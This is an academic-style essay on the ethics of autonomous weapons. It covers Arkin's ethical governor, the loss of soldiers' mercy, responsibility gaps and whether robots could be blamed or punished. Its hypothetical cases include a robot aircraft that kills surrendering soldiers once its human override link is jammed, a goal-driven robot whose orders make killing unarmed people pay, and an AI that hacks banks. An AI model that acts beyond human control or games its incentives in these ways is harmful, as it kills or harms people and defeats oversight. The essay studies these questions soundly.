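5. An enemy officer can't pass on his own permission to a machine, so he wrongs the soldier by sending it to kill him.

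For the last step, they use the example of a client who allows her accountant to look at her financial records. This doesn't allow him to send them to another firm.

The fourth step depends on what it takes to have duties. A robot could follow every rule about killing and still not understand why the rules matter. On this view, people understand the value of someone else's life because they care about their own and know that it will end. A machine has no such life. According to the same argument, a soldier would be wronged in the same way if the enemy sent trained dogs or children to kill him.

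If they are right, a perfect governor would make no difference, because no one would be a legitimate target for the robot, not even an armed soldier in the middle of an attack.

Skerker and colleagues consider an objection with two cases. If the robot is simple, it is only a tool, so the officer is the one who targets the enemy. If it is sophisticated enough to follow the laws of war, it must understand moral reasons, so soldiers could give up their claims to it. Skerker and colleagues accept the point about simple robots but deny that a sophisticated robot must understand moral reasons. It could follow the rules better than people just by seeing more accurately and reacting faster.

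The point these critics concede may be enough to exempt Arkin's design from their objection. His governor checks a proposed attack against a short list of rules, and people choose the class of targets and the area. That looks more like a complicated tool than an agent. For the objection to apply, the critics would have to show that the robot is enough of an agent to take over targeting from the officer but not enough of one to have duties, and it is hard to say where that level of agency begins.

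The third step also has a problem. The theory describes an agreement that soldiers can reasonably be taken to accept, partly because they benefit from it, even though they never sign it. If governed robots were much better than soldiers at sparing people who surrendered, troops on both sides might benefit from letting enemy officers use the robots. The troops would then be giving the claim up to the officers, who certainly have duties.

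The theory's three defenders apply it to volunteers and leave aside the more complicated case of conscripts. They say they aren't trying to prove that using autonomous weapons is always wrong. One of them doesn't share the feeling that being killed by a robot is worse than being killed by a terrorist.

### The power to refrain

Leveringhaus rejects the idea that autonomous weapons are uniquely disrespectful, but he thinks something is lost when a person no longer carries out the attack. Soldiers have often not fired at the enemy even when ordered to. Once a robot has selected a target that its program allows, it will attack, and no person is there who could decide against it.

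A governor doesn't restore this power. It can stop the robot from firing, but only for reasons its designers wrote down. A soldier might see a young enemy sentry writing a letter and decide not to shoot him. The sentry is a lawful target, no church or hospital is nearby, and no civilian would be hurt, so the governor would let the robot kill him.

One objection to Leveringhaus's argument is that enemy soldiers have no right to be spared, so it isn't obvious why the loss of mercy matters. He answers that killing someone can be permissible without being desirable, especially when the person has done nothing except be in the wrong place. Another objection is that modern weapons have already made mercy less likely. NATO's pilots over Kosovo, for example, flew at 15,000 feet and never saw the people they bombed. He replies that a pilot still has to decide whether to release the bomb, but he admits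 that some existing weapons may be more troubling than we usually assume.

The most serious difficulty is that nobody owes an enemy soldier this mercy. Leveringhaus accepts that the benefit could therefore outweigh the loss if robots saved enough lives. His argument only raises the standard for the robots, by requiring a large reduction in deaths and putting the burden of proof on their defenders.

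A soldier who is free to hold fire is also free to do worse than ordered. The pilot in the Apache video could have refused to shoot the wounded man, but didn't. A governor with a working rule about the wounded would have prevented that shooting, while a merciful soldier might have spared the sentry. Weighing these against each other would require knowing how often soldiers show mercy to lawful targets, which the Iraq survey's questions about mistreatment don't measure.

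## Which people answer for a wrongful killing

A robot that broke the laws of war less often than soldiers do would still sometimes kill people it should have spared. When a soldier does this, a court can ask what he saw and why he fired. When a robot does it, investigators have to look for a responsible person among those who designed, tested and deployed it. Some philosophers think that in certain cases nobody is responsible, and they call this a responsibility gap.

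An invented case shows where such a gap might be. Eight enemy soldiers climb out of a trench and walk towards the opposing lines to surrender, holding their rifles above their heads with both hands. A robot aircraft with a governor is searching the area. An active rule in the governor forbids attacking anyone who has surrendered, but the aircraft's image classifier, a neural network trained on labelled pictures, labels the men as an infantry attack. The governor therefore receives no evidence of a surrender. Its orders require attacks on enemy infantry and no civilians are nearby, so it permits the attack, and all eight men die. The operator had a stop button, but it could not work because the enemy was jamming the radio link.

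Investigators find nothing wrong with the rules, and the governor applied each one as written. In tests, the classifier had recognised surrender in 980 of 1,000 scenes, and the officer who accepted responsibility for the mission knew this figure. But none of the scenes showed soldiers holding their rifles over their heads, and the classifier nearly always mistakes this gesture for an attack.

### Control, knowledge and machines that learn

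Philosophers usually hold someone responsible for an outcome only if the person had control, including the freedom to act differently, and knew the relevant facts. In *Lethal Military Robots*, Royakkers and Olsthoorn (2018) include in the knowledge condition what the person could reasonably be expected to know. A driver who hits a cyclist he didn't see is still to blame if he never looked in the mirror.

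In the surrender case, the officer chose to launch the robot, but nobody chose to attack surrendering men. Nobody knew the classifier was faulty, though perhaps somebody should have.

Andreas Matthias, who later objected to governors, named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004), where he argued that a machine's operating manual normally divides responsibility between its maker and its user. A man who burns down his house while using a candle in the ordinary way is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Society shares the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault, as when a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and it falls into a hole.

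Matthias thought learning machines would make such cases much more common. One of his examples is a robot dog that learns it can save its battery by galloping, then runs into a child and injures him. The parents did not tell it to gallop, and the manufacturer could not have predicted that it would. Nobody had enough control over the machine to be responsible for what it did. Matthias did not think giving up such machines was realistic.

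He also contrasted neural networks with programs whose rules people can read and correct. A governed robot contains both. A lawyer reading the governor's rules could have noticed if one about surrender were missing, but nobody could have told from inspecting the network that it would fail to recognise men with raised rifles.

Unlike the robot dog, the classifier could not learn during a mission, because Arkin ruled that out. The engineers had therefore tested the same network that killed the eight men, and one more test scene might have revealed the fault. This gave them more control over the classifier than the dog's makers had over its gallop.

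### Sparrow's argument for a ban

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made the gap into an argument against using autonomous weapons at all. It has six steps:

1. An army can fight justly only if we can fairly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. We can't fairly hold programmers responsible for the actions of a sufficiently autonomous weapon.
3. We can't fairly hold the commanding officer responsible for them.
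4. We can't hold the machine responsible.
5. Nobody else is left. (Sparrow doesn't set this out as a separate step, but his conclusion depends on it.)
6. Armies may therefore not use such weapons.

Sparrow supports the first premise by appealing to respect, as in his later objection to killing by robot. The relatives of a dead enemy are entitled to know who decided to kill him, and why. There is also a practical reason, since a court can't deter war crimes if it has nobody to prosecute. He accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons that make it typically impossible to find a responsible person.

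Sparrow gives two reasons for the second premise. If the makers warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the army took on that risk by using it. And the more a weapon acts on what it has learned, the less its programmers can predict or control it. Sparrow compares the programmers to parents, whom we don't blame for what their children do after leaving home. The same loss of control supports the third premise, because if a weapon really chooses its own targets, the officer who gives it orders doesn't determine what it does. Sparrow also rejects holding the machine responsible, because it can't suffer and so nobody could punish it.

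Sparrow's closest comparison is with child soldiers. A child with a rifle makes too many decisions of his own for his commander to control him, but doesn't understand enough to deserve punishment. Sparrow thinks advanced weapons would also fall between a tool and a responsible adult. An army could still choose to blame the commander, but this might mean punishing him for something he couldn't control.

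Sparrow also uses a case of surrender, but the robot in it knows that the soldiers have given up and bombs them anyway, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources or because it wants revenge for other robots. Sparrow's robot has something like beliefs and values, which it can revise, whereas the robot with the governor has only made an error. Sparrow concedes that if a weapon's autonomy only makes it somewhat unpredictable, using it may be similar enough to firing artillery that the officer remains responsible, as with shells that land in the wrong place.

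In another of his examples, which is closer to the eight deaths, a fighter pilot relies on a computer that turns radar data into icons marked friend or enemy. If an icon is wrong and the pilot shoots down a friendly aircraft, it isn't clear that he is responsible, even though he made the final decision. The governor depends on the classifier in much the same way. A human officer who approved the attack on the trench after seeing only the label would also have been in the pilot's position.

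### Holding the commander responsible

Arkin mainly disputes premise 3. The robot's rules are fixed before the mission, and an operator accepts responsibility for them on record, so investigators know from the start who accepted it. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, object that this misses Sparrow's point, because he was asking about robots that can set their own goals, and a robot with unbreakable limits is no longer one of them.

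Arkin's reply hasn't solved Sparrow's puzzle, because the officer accepted responsibility for the rules, and the rules were not at fault. She had also seen the test result, but she could not have learned about the raised rifles from it. An army doesn't need to solve the puzzle, though, if it can avoid building the robots that cause it.

Royakkers and Olsthoorn also attack premise 3. They point out that even when a robot is fully autonomous, people plan the operation, set the limits and decide to launch it. They cite Armin Krishnan, who would blame the manufacturer if the robot went outside its specified limits, and the commander if he used it where that was illegal. Neither condition covers the eight deaths, because the manufacturer had promised a classifier that usually recognised surrender, which it did, and the commander had sent the robot to a lawful battlefield.

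For such cases, they draw on Charles Dunlap's view that a commander needs a reasonable understanding of what the weapon will foreseeably do, but isn't responsible for what nobody could foresee. Whether a killing was foreseeable can depend on how we describe it. Suppose that the classifier had a 2% chance of missing each surrender, as its test result suggested. It would then have about a 64% chance of missing at least one of 50 surrenders. The officer couldn't have known which group would die, but the army could have known that some group probably would. Whoever accepted the 2% miss rate should have to defend that decision, perhaps by showing that soldiers miss surrenders more often. But the eight men died from a fault that the tests hadn't measured, so this person's knowledge was incomplete too.

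Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, compares the commander's position with that of leaders whose soldiers committed a crime in Iraq. The American soldier Steven Green and three others from his platoon took part in the rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old girl, and Green also killed her parents and her six-year-old sister. The Army had enlisted him despite a criminal record. Before the murders, he had written on an intake form for a mental health screening that his only interest was killing Iraqis. Schieman blames Green fully, but he also blames the leaders who kept him on duty. He argues that commanders always share responsibility for the violence they direct, so if nobody else could share responsibility for what an autonomous agent does, no soldier has ever acted autonomously.

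This shows that a commander can be to blame for an act he neither ordered nor wanted. But Green's leaders had plenty of warning, whereas the officer who launched the robot had a good test report. Green could also take his own share of the blame. Schieman answers that the robot is a sophisticated tool, so all the responsibility belongs to people. That seems right, but when a tool fails through a defect nobody could reasonably have found, we usually call it an accident.

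### Accepting responsibility in advance

Champagne and Tonkens accept premises 2 and 4, and they agree that blaming an officer afterwards is unfair. They object to premise 3 because an officer could volunteer beforehand to take responsibility, which they call "blank check" responsibility. A president or general would publicly agree to take the blame and the punishment for whatever the robots did, as a condition of holding the office and in return for its prestige. In their view, if nobody would agree to these terms, the army should not use the robots.

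They compare the volunteer with a ship's captain, who answers for her officers' mistakes even when she did nothing to cause them. The volunteer's agreement would have to be free and informed. Anyone who forced her to sign would bear the responsibility instead. They also suggest asking serving officers whether they would sign, since a general refusal might be enough to stop the weapons.

The proposal would probably make leaders more careful. A general who expected to go to prison for a massacre would want to know how the enemy surrenders before he approved the classifier. But agreeing to take the blame doesn't make someone blameworthy. A mother who offers to serve her son's sentence for murder doesn't become a murderer, and a court would refuse her offer. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, published in May 2026, Filler describes a US Navy captain who is asleep in her cabin when her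 crew's negligence causes a collision. She loses her command because she was supposed to build a crew that could act responsibly without her. Her case doesn't establish personal guilt either, because losing command is a much lighter penalty than prison and is easier to justify without such guilt.

A blank check therefore works best for penalties tied to the job, such as dismissal or loss of rank. The families of the eight men would know whom to hold to account, but they might not consider a general's early retirement a just response to eight deaths.

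### Sharing responsibility, and designing for it

Sparrow considers the programmer, the commander and the machine one at a time. Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, argues that responsibility in war often belongs to several people jointly. In one example, a soldier reports a man who seems to be planting a bomb, analysts study video from a drone, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. They act together towards a shared end, so each is morally responsible for the killing, jointly with the others. Under an army's own rules, the commander may still be the only one officially responsible.

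Miller separates three kinds of responsibility. A volcano or a robot can be causally responsible for a death, but only people can be morally responsible. Institutional responsibility comes with a role, such as that of an analyst or a commander, and institutions can create new roles. An army could therefore close a gap in responsibility before anything went wrong. It might make one officer responsible for how well the robot recognises surrender, give her the power to ground it, and require her to find out how enemy soldiers surrender. If she had never asked a prisoner about this, she would be to blame for the eight deaths. This challenges premises 2, 3 and 5, because it gives people duties they can carry out and adds people whom Sparrow left out.

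Miller discusses a mistake much like the one at the trench, in which a robot destroys a civilian vehicle and nobody can intervene. In his view, leaders who deploy such a weapon despite the risk are responsible, other things being equal, and so are designers and operators who knew of the risk. He would prohibit weapons that people can't override once they are active. The aircraft became such a weapon when the enemy jammed its link, so on his view the main wrong was letting it attack without a link. An army could program its robots to hold fire whenever they lose contact, but the enemy could then stop them from firing by jamming their links.

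Filler, writing for a US defence institute, the Daniel K. Inouye Asia-Pacific Center for Security Studies, goes further and argues that any accountability gap results from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice", not from the technology. One of his examples is software trained in cities to recognise hostile behaviour, which will flag the same behaviour in the countryside, where it may be ordinary. Filler blames the person who relied on the software's certification without considering where it would be used. He thinks that a commander who can't explain when and why a system is reliable has not earned the authority to use it for killing.

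He also warns that a targeting process can consist of so many small steps that each person feels like a technician and nobody feels responsible for the death. Miller's approach runs this risk. If 40 people each made a small and reasonable contribution to the attack on the trench, calling them jointly responsible might not change what any of them does. Giving specific duties to particular people is more useful. Matthias seems to have moved some way in this direction. In The Irish Times (2023), he said that closing the gap meant tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

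Filler is probably right about most cases. If the enemy's own manual tells soldiers to surrender by raising their rifles, the testers should have known. But he is wrong about "any" gap unless it is always negligent to use a system that might have an undiscovered fault. Almost every new weapon might have one. He himself says that a commander who rejects a more discriminating system because it is less proven also accepts avoidable harm.

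### Whether somebody must always be responsible

Other critics reject premise 1. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a handbook chapter, argues that autonomous systems don't necessarily create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap wouldn't necessarily be a problem. The premise is hard to defend as a description of war, because armies often kill people by mistake and find no one at fault. A human soldier who honestly mistook the eight men for attackers in the smoke might not be to blame either. So Sparrow must mean that there ought to be someone to hold responsible, which raises the question of why such a person is needed.

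The victims' families might want to know what happened, to receive compensation, to be sure that it won't happen again, and to see someone punished. The robot's logs could help explain what happened, and a government could pay compensation and ground the aircraft. Only punishment requires a guilty person, and punishing someone when nobody was guilty would be a second injustice.

Societies already accept deaths of this kind on the roads. Traffic kills more than a million people a year worldwide, and some crashes happen even though the driver, the manufacturer and the road's engineers all took reasonable care. Insurers pay, and we keep driving because we think cars are worth the risk. Matthias noted that a society can make a similar choice about a risky machine, such as one that diagnoses lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available.

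The comparison helps show that an unavoidable accident need not make a technology immoral. But most people who run the risks of traffic also benefit from it, and in a democracy they have some influence over speed limits and safety rules. The eight soldiers got nothing from the enemy's robot and had no say in its error rate. The makers of the cancer test had also set it to report cancer when in doubt, which is the safer error. A weapon's designers could similarly set it to treat doubtful cases as surrenders. If they chose not to because attackers might exploit this, the error at the trench was partly the result of their choice.

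### Command responsibility and state responsibility

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty of crimes that his subordinates commit. A prosecutor must generally show that the commander knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take "all necessary and reasonable measures" to prevent or punish them. Royakkers and Olsthoorn think this doctrine will usually cover the use of armed robots.

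Command responsibility fits the surrender case badly, because it depends on a subordinate's crime and a robot can't commit one. A prosecutor could instead charge the commander with his own crime, but would have to prove that he had the guilty state of mind the offence requires. Accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the robot did would not amount to that state of mind, and an honest belief in a good test report would be a strong defence. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, warn that holding people responsible without real control is unfair and may also be difficult to enforce in court.

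A state can be responsible for a wrongful killing even if no individual is found guilty. Under Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and may have to pay compensation if it breaks the rules. The state that launched the aircraft could not avoid responsibility by blaming the software, because its own officers sent the aircraft out. But it might argue that an honest and reasonable mistake about a target doesn't break the rules.

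Governments can also pay without settling that question. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians who died when the *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655, but it did not admit legal liability. State responsibility gives families a government to claim against, which weakens premise 5. It doesn't satisfy Sparrow, who wanted individuals to answer for wrongful deaths, because taxpayers provide the money and nobody is demoted or dismissed.

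### Whether the governor narrows the gap

A governor makes some causes of a wrongful killing much easier to trace to a person. The table gives six ways the eight men might have died.

| What went wrong | Who would probably answer for it | Where investigators would look |
|---|---|---|
| The governor had no rule about surrender | The designers and lawyers who wrote the rules | The stored rules |
| Someone had switched the rule off | The staff who prepared the mission | The mission's settings |
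| Two officers overrode the rule | Both officers | The override log |
| The certainty threshold was too low | The staff who set it | The mission's settings, if the army kept them |
| The testers ignored a known way of surrendering | The testers and whoever approved their work | Test records, outside the governor |
| Careful testers missed an unusual way of surrendering | Perhaps nobody | Test records and a new investigation |

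The governor helps with the first four. If a robot ran on a single neural network, investigators might be unable to tell a missing rule from a mistake in recognition, and everyone involved could blame the network. Fixed rules remove that excuse, but they help much less with the last two, because the governor's log would show only that the classifier had reported an infantry attack.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two conditions for meaningful human control, which reveal the same weakness. Under "tracking", the system must respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under "tracing", people must be able to trace each outcome to at least one human in the chain of design and use. The governor responded to its designers' reason for sparing people who surrender, but the aircraft did not respond to these men's surrender. Investigators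 could trace the attack to the officer who launched it, although she did not understand the fault that caused it.

Filler makes a related distinction between traceability and accountability. A log can show how a machine reached its output, but someone still has to answer for the consequences. A detailed log may make it less likely that anyone does, if officers point to a list of correctly applied rules as proof that they did nothing wrong.

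Even when nobody is to blame for the first killing, an officer can be to blame for a later one. Once investigators have found the fault, the army knows that every aircraft with the same classifier will probably attack men who hold their rifles over their heads. An officer who sends one out without a correction has the knowledge and control that were missing before. Armies could avoid that knowledge by not investigating, so they would need a duty to find out whom their robots have killed. Otherwise, an army might record the deaths of the eight men as a successful attack on enemy infantry.

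## Whether the machine can bear a restricted form of responsibility

If careful testers missed an unusual way of surrendering, perhaps no person deserves blame for the deaths of the eight soldiers at the trench. Some philosophers have asked whether the machine could bear part of the responsibility in such cases. They don't expect a robot to answer for a killing in every way that an adult human does. The term "restricted responsibility" describes several separate views of this kind.

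Dumouchel (2021), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, would reject all of them. He thinks we should look for responsibility "among humans only", because even an autonomous weapon is a tool that people use against other people. He also points out that confusion about who is responsible is older than autonomous weapons. When a remotely piloted drone fires a missile, the pilot pulls the trigger while a sensor operator in the next seat keeps a laser on the target, and outsiders often can't tell who made the decision. Dumouchel regards the secrecy around such strikes as a political choice.

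### Six parts of responsibility

The word "responsible" has several senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists responsibility for the duties of a role, for causing something and for harm that breaks the law, along with the capacity to be responsible. It is useful to ask separately whether an armed robot caused the harm, had a task, can explain its actions, can pay compensation, deserves blame and can be punished.

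The aircraft certainly caused the eight deaths, but that is not enough to make it morally responsible for them. Hurricanes also kill people, but as Asaro points out in *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*, nobody regards them as moral agents. Knowing the cause helps investigators identify which machine to ground and examine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Joel Feinberg's analysis of liability, which requires the agent to have been at fault as well as to have caused the harm.

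The aircraft's task was to attack enemy infantry and spare anyone who surrendered. Hellström wants people to judge how ethically a battlefield robot performs, much as they judge whether a robot vacuum cleaner removes dust without ruining the furniture. By that standard the aircraft did badly, and its commander should take the task away from it. But doing a task badly doesn't imply neglecting a duty, just as a lock can be bad at keeping burglars out without owing us anything.

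A governed robot's actions are easier to explain than those of most machines. Arkin's governor reports the rule that blocked an attack, and designers could make it list the grounds for a permitted one. At the trench, the list would have shown an identified infantry attack, an order to engage infantry and no prohibition that applied, so investigators would have known to examine the identification. But a court can also ask a soldier why he took raised rifles for an attack, whether he now thinks he was wrong and what he would do next time. The classifier can't answer the first question, and the governor can't answer the other two.

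Companies can pay compensation even though they are not human beings. They own property and sign contracts, and people can sue them. Asaro recommends starting from the law because courts have found ways to hold companies responsible before anyone has settled what moral agency is.

But a robot owns nothing, so a state would have to create a fund in its name. Suppose a court awards the eight families $4 million and the aircraft's fund contains $1 million. If the families can claim only from the fund, each gets $125,000 instead of $500,000, and the army saves $3 million by making its aircraft a legal person. The fund would be harmless if the state also had to pay any shortfall, but ordinary insurance would then serve the same purpose.

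That leaves blame and punishment, which divide the philosophers most sharply.

### Asaro's continuum

Asaro thinks it is a mistake to sort everything that acts into moral agents and amoral ones. He describes a continuum between them, along which robots might move as they become more sophisticated.

| Level | What the machine can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Amoral | Extends a person's own actions | A gun |
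| Moral significance | Makes choices with serious consequences, but doesn't recognise them as moral | An aviation system that overrides a dangerous command |
| Moral intelligence | Applies an ethical system that people built into it | A robot with Arkin's governor |
| Dynamic moral intelligence | Learns ethical lessons or develops its own ethical system | A robot that revises its rules about civilians |
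| Full moral agency | May need consciousness, the ability to feel pain or fear death, and the ability to evaluate its own ethical system | An adult human |

He models the levels in between on how we treat children. They can't sign contracts or buy alcohol, and we don't hold them fully responsible for what they do. The law therefore already treats some people as only partly responsible, and he thinks we could come to understand robots in a similar way.

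The comparison between a child and a robot with a governor is weaker than it first appears. We blame a ten-year-old a little for hitting her brother because she knows it hurts him, and because blame helps her become an adult who doesn't hit people. The governor has no such knowledge, and its rules won't change unless somebody edits them. Having intermediate abilities doesn't make something partly responsible either. A pocket calculator can do more than an abacus and less than an accountant, but nobody partly blames it for a false tax return.

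Asaro warns against treating robots as moral agents too early, because people could then avoid responsibility for what they do through robots. He thinks that even if a robot could learn ethical rules, the designer of its learning method would still be responsible for how well the method worked. He also thinks full moral agency would bring rights to life and liberty. An army could hardly own a robot with such rights or send it on a mission it was unlikely to survive.

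### Hellström's autonomous power

Hellström noticed that "autonomy" is a poor guide to how much responsibility people assign to a machine. A landmine is fully autonomous, because it explodes on its own, but nobody would blame it for a death. He therefore introduced autonomous power, which measures how much an agent can do, perceive and decide on its own, and at what level. A landmine has very little because it performs only one action, in response to one kind of event. The Phalanx gun has more, and a humanoid robot from a science fiction film would have nearly as much as a person.

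Hellström proposed that our tendency to assign moral responsibility to a robot increases with its autonomous power. He supports this partly with the example of the chain of command. We hold a politician responsible for a great deal because she has many options and wide freedom to choose among them. A general has to work within the politician's decisions, and we assign little responsibility to a private, whose strict orders leave little choice. Hellström expects people to treat robots the same way once officers start giving them vague orders such as "Secure that hill".

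A cruise missile finds its way by comparing the ground below with stored maps and pictures, but Hellström thinks most people would still assign it no responsibility. He suspects this might change if the missile talked to its commander in flight and suggested a different target.

Hellström considers the ability to learn decisive. Once a robot has learned from experience, its designers and users have less control over what it does, which is why Matthias thought that nobody could be responsible for the galloping robot dog. But a robot that learns from praise and blame behaves better after people criticise it. Hellström thinks that it may make sense to "punish" such a robot, and that it might even meet Aristotle's standard for a responsible agent, being worthy of praise or blame.

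Being able to learn from criticism may be necessary for deserving blame, but it can't be enough. Treating it as enough is an attractive answer to the responsibility gap, because blame would go wherever it could do some good. But an email program learns from every message its user marks as spam, and no one thinks it deserves blame for the spam it let through.

Hellström mostly avoids this problem by treating responsibility as something people assign to one another under their own norms, and leaving aside what it consists of. His proposition is a prediction about people, and he says that even if we were inclined to blame robots, that wouldn't justify doing so.

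He also insists that responsibility need not be a fixed quantity that people divide up. Parents share responsibility for what a small child does, and an officer who gives a soldier an order remains responsible for its results. So even if the aircraft at the trench bore some responsibility, the officer who launched it could still bear as much as before.

### Whether a robot could deserve blame

Hellström cites the philosopher Deborah Johnson's view that machines don't have mental states such as intention, and never will, so they can never be morally responsible. The aircraft fits this description because its aim of attacking infantry came from its orders. But the objection isn't decisive by itself, since we blame people for harm they didn't intend, such as a driver who hits a cyclist after forgetting to look in the mirror.

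*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes a model by the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues that links blame for an unintended harm to obligations and to the ability to prevent it. The aircraft fails this test as well, because its classifier could not recognise a surrender with raised rifles. The testers are better candidates for blame, since they had an obligation to look for such gestures and perhaps the means to find this one.

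The philosopher Zac Cogley argues in The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* that a more advanced robot could deserve blame without being able to feel anything. People in war behave in ways that nobody can list in advance, so he thinks that a program with static rules could not work successfully among them. A robot would have to learn from its mistakes, and people learn about many of their own from other people's criticism. The robot would therefore need something that does the work of guilt. He calls this "machine guilt" and gives it three parts:

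- a way to represent that an action was wrong
- a way to represent how serious the wrong was
- a mechanism by which these change how the robot evaluates such actions in future

Cogley then considers two purposes of blame, which are to mark an act as wrong and to get the wrongdoer to acknowledge it. He concludes that a robot would deserve blame if it did something wrong, admitted it and changed, because blame would then serve both purposes. The robot's responsibility would be restricted to the work it was trained for, just as a program that plays Go brilliantly can't play chess.

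He mentions the guilt score in Arkin's ethical adapter as a rudimentary system of this kind. The adapter has crude versions of the first two parts of machine guilt but lacks the third. A higher score only switches off weapons, so if a review restored them, the robot would judge the same attack the same way.

Cogley's argument is weakest where it moves from acknowledging a wrong to deserving blame for it. A bank's computer can send a customer a letter that admits an error, apologises and reports that the bank has fixed the fault, and the customer will still blame the bank. Cogley describes human guilt as caring about having done wrong, but he doesn't require the robot to experience anything. That omission won't trouble someone who thinks blame is mainly a way to improve behaviour. Others think we blame people for ill will or indifference, and a machine's lack of concern, like a falling rock's,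 is not an insult to anyone.

Gogoshin (2021) argues in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* that the ways we actually hold people responsible reflect and encourage a limited kind of moral agency, of which some robots are capable, rather than the demanding kind that philosophers usually describe. A man who keeps to the speed limit only because he fears a fine does most of what we ask of drivers. If we accept that from him, it seems inconsistent to exclude a robot because it follows the rules without caring about them.

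This is the argument for restricted responsibility that most favours Arkin's design, because the governor follows rules. The argument works less well after something has gone wrong. A fine will probably make the driver slow down, but nothing we tell the aircraft about the eight men will change what it does at the next trench.

### Punishing a robot

As Cogley recounts it, Sparrow's case against punishing robots is a dilemma. An army could frustrate an advanced robot's goals by locking it up or destroying it, but Sparrow wouldn't call this punishment unless the robot suffered, and in a way that would make us feel we had done a serious wrong if it turned out to be innocent. If engineers could build such a robot, sending it into battle would endanger another morally important being, which defeats the purpose of replacing soldiers.

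*Punishing Robots* replies that most of what we want from punishment doesn't depend on suffering. It considers four functions:

- Incapacitation prevents an offender from acting again. An army can switch a robot off or destroy it.
- Rehabilitation corrects the offender. Engineers can reprogram or retrain a robot, although they might have to scrap one whose software they could not correct.
- Deterrence gives an agent a reason not to offend. A commander can build such a reason into the robot's orders.
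- Retribution makes offenders suffer because they deserve it. This is impossible with a robot that can't suffer.

The claim about deterrence is the least obvious. In one example, a robot has orders to clear a house of armed opponents, and its goal is for a human reviewer to declare the mission a success. If it kills anyone who is unarmed, the reviewer will declare the mission a failure with a probability of 90%. Let p be the robot's chance of success if it spares everyone who is unarmed, and let q be its chance of clearing the house if it doesn't. Killing an unarmed person then helps the robot only if

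0.1 × q > p

Even if killing someone guaranteed that the robot would clear the house (q = 1), the robot would kill only if its chance of success was otherwise below 10%.

But the order has a serious flaw. After the robot has killed one unarmed person, its chance of success is at most 10% however many more it kills, so the order gives it no reason to spare the others. *Punishing Robots* concedes a similar problem with an order that permits up to three civilian deaths. If there are three civilians in each of four rooms and the robot has cleared the first three rooms without killing any, it could throw grenades into the last without exceeding the limit. A commander could reduce the problem by changing the orders as the mission progressed.

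Neither order would have saved the men at the trench, because a threat can deter an agent only from what it recognises it is doing, and the aircraft's software had registered an attack by infantry.

Setting a robot's goals in advance is also closer to control than to punishment. *Punishing Robots* gives good reasons to think an army could restrain robots without being able to punish them. This weakens Sparrow's case for a ban but doesn't show that the robots would be responsible for anything.

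The same paper proposes giving up retribution altogether. It notes that nations often let war criminals go unpunished to secure peace, as the Allies did when they gave Emperor Hirohito of Japan immunity. But people who give up retribution in such bargains get peace in return, whereas the families of the eight soldiers would have to give it up so that the enemy could keep using its robots.

Cogley thinks we could do something close to punishing a robot, which he calls "punishment*". It means disabling or destroying the robot in a way that expresses condemnation. The robot, other robots and human soldiers could learn from milder forms of this. He also thinks punishment* would show the enemy that the army took the deaths seriously.

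He admits that designers could instead make a robot correct itself as soon as someone told it that it had done wrong. The ceremony would then be purely symbolic, and its value would depend on the people watching. The families might take little comfort in seeing one aircraft destroyed if twenty others with the same classifier flew the next morning.

The philosopher John Danaher, whose argument Cogley discusses, predicted that people wouldn't want to punish robots because robots don't seem to deserve it. He worried that people would look for a human scapegoat, perhaps an innocent programmer. Cogley, however, expects people to find punishing a robot satisfying, and cites experiments in which people blamed a robot.

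### Whom people blame

In *It's the Computer's Fault*, Friedman and Millett (1995) interviewed 29 male undergraduates studying computer science about two scenarios. In one, a computer's mistakes gave some patients too much radiation, and in the other, a computer rejected qualified job applicants. Twenty-four students (83%) thought that computers made decisions or had intentions, and six (21%) consistently held them morally responsible for the errors. At least 18 students therefore attributed some kind of agency to computers without consistently blaming them. The sample is small and contains no women, but the students knew more than most people about how computers work.

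In another experiment, participants had to find seven items in a scavenger hunt to win $20. The researchers made the task easy enough for everyone to succeed, but a humanoid robot called Robovie insisted that participants had found only five items, which cost them the prize. According to the University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012), most participants argued with the robot, and 65% later said it was at least partly to blame.

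The experimenters were secretly controlling Robovie, but 71% of the participants thought it was working by itself. Cogley adds that none of them held a vending machine accountable, while most thought a human would be fully accountable. They placed the robot in between, which roughly matches the idea of restricted responsibility. But the dispute was over $20, so it is weak evidence of how people would react to a massacre.

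A robot's design affects how much people blame it. Hellström describes an experiment by Kim and Hinds in which people blamed a delivery robot more when it decided for itself whether to continue than when it asked a human to confirm. They blamed it less if it explained its behaviour. In earlier research by Hinds and colleagues, people who worked with a robot took more responsibility for their own work if the robot looked less human. NC State University similarly reports that participants usually blamed the robot for an error when researchers told them that it was autonomous and that a human was only monitoring it, which is the role of an operator "on the loop".

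In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) describe three studies, with 628 participants in total, that used stories about automated driving, medicine and military decisions. Participants put more blame on whichever agent had broken a norm, and it made no difference whether that agent was a human or a machine. In the last study, blaming one agent more led participants to blame the other less.

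*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) tested a case in which an AI tells a person to generate money, and the person independently decides to hack banks. The person received an average blame rating of 94 from 86 participants, and the AI received 25. When the AI did the hacking, participants blamed it more than the person. If people think about weapons in the same way, they will tend to blame the robot that fires more than the officer who launched it.

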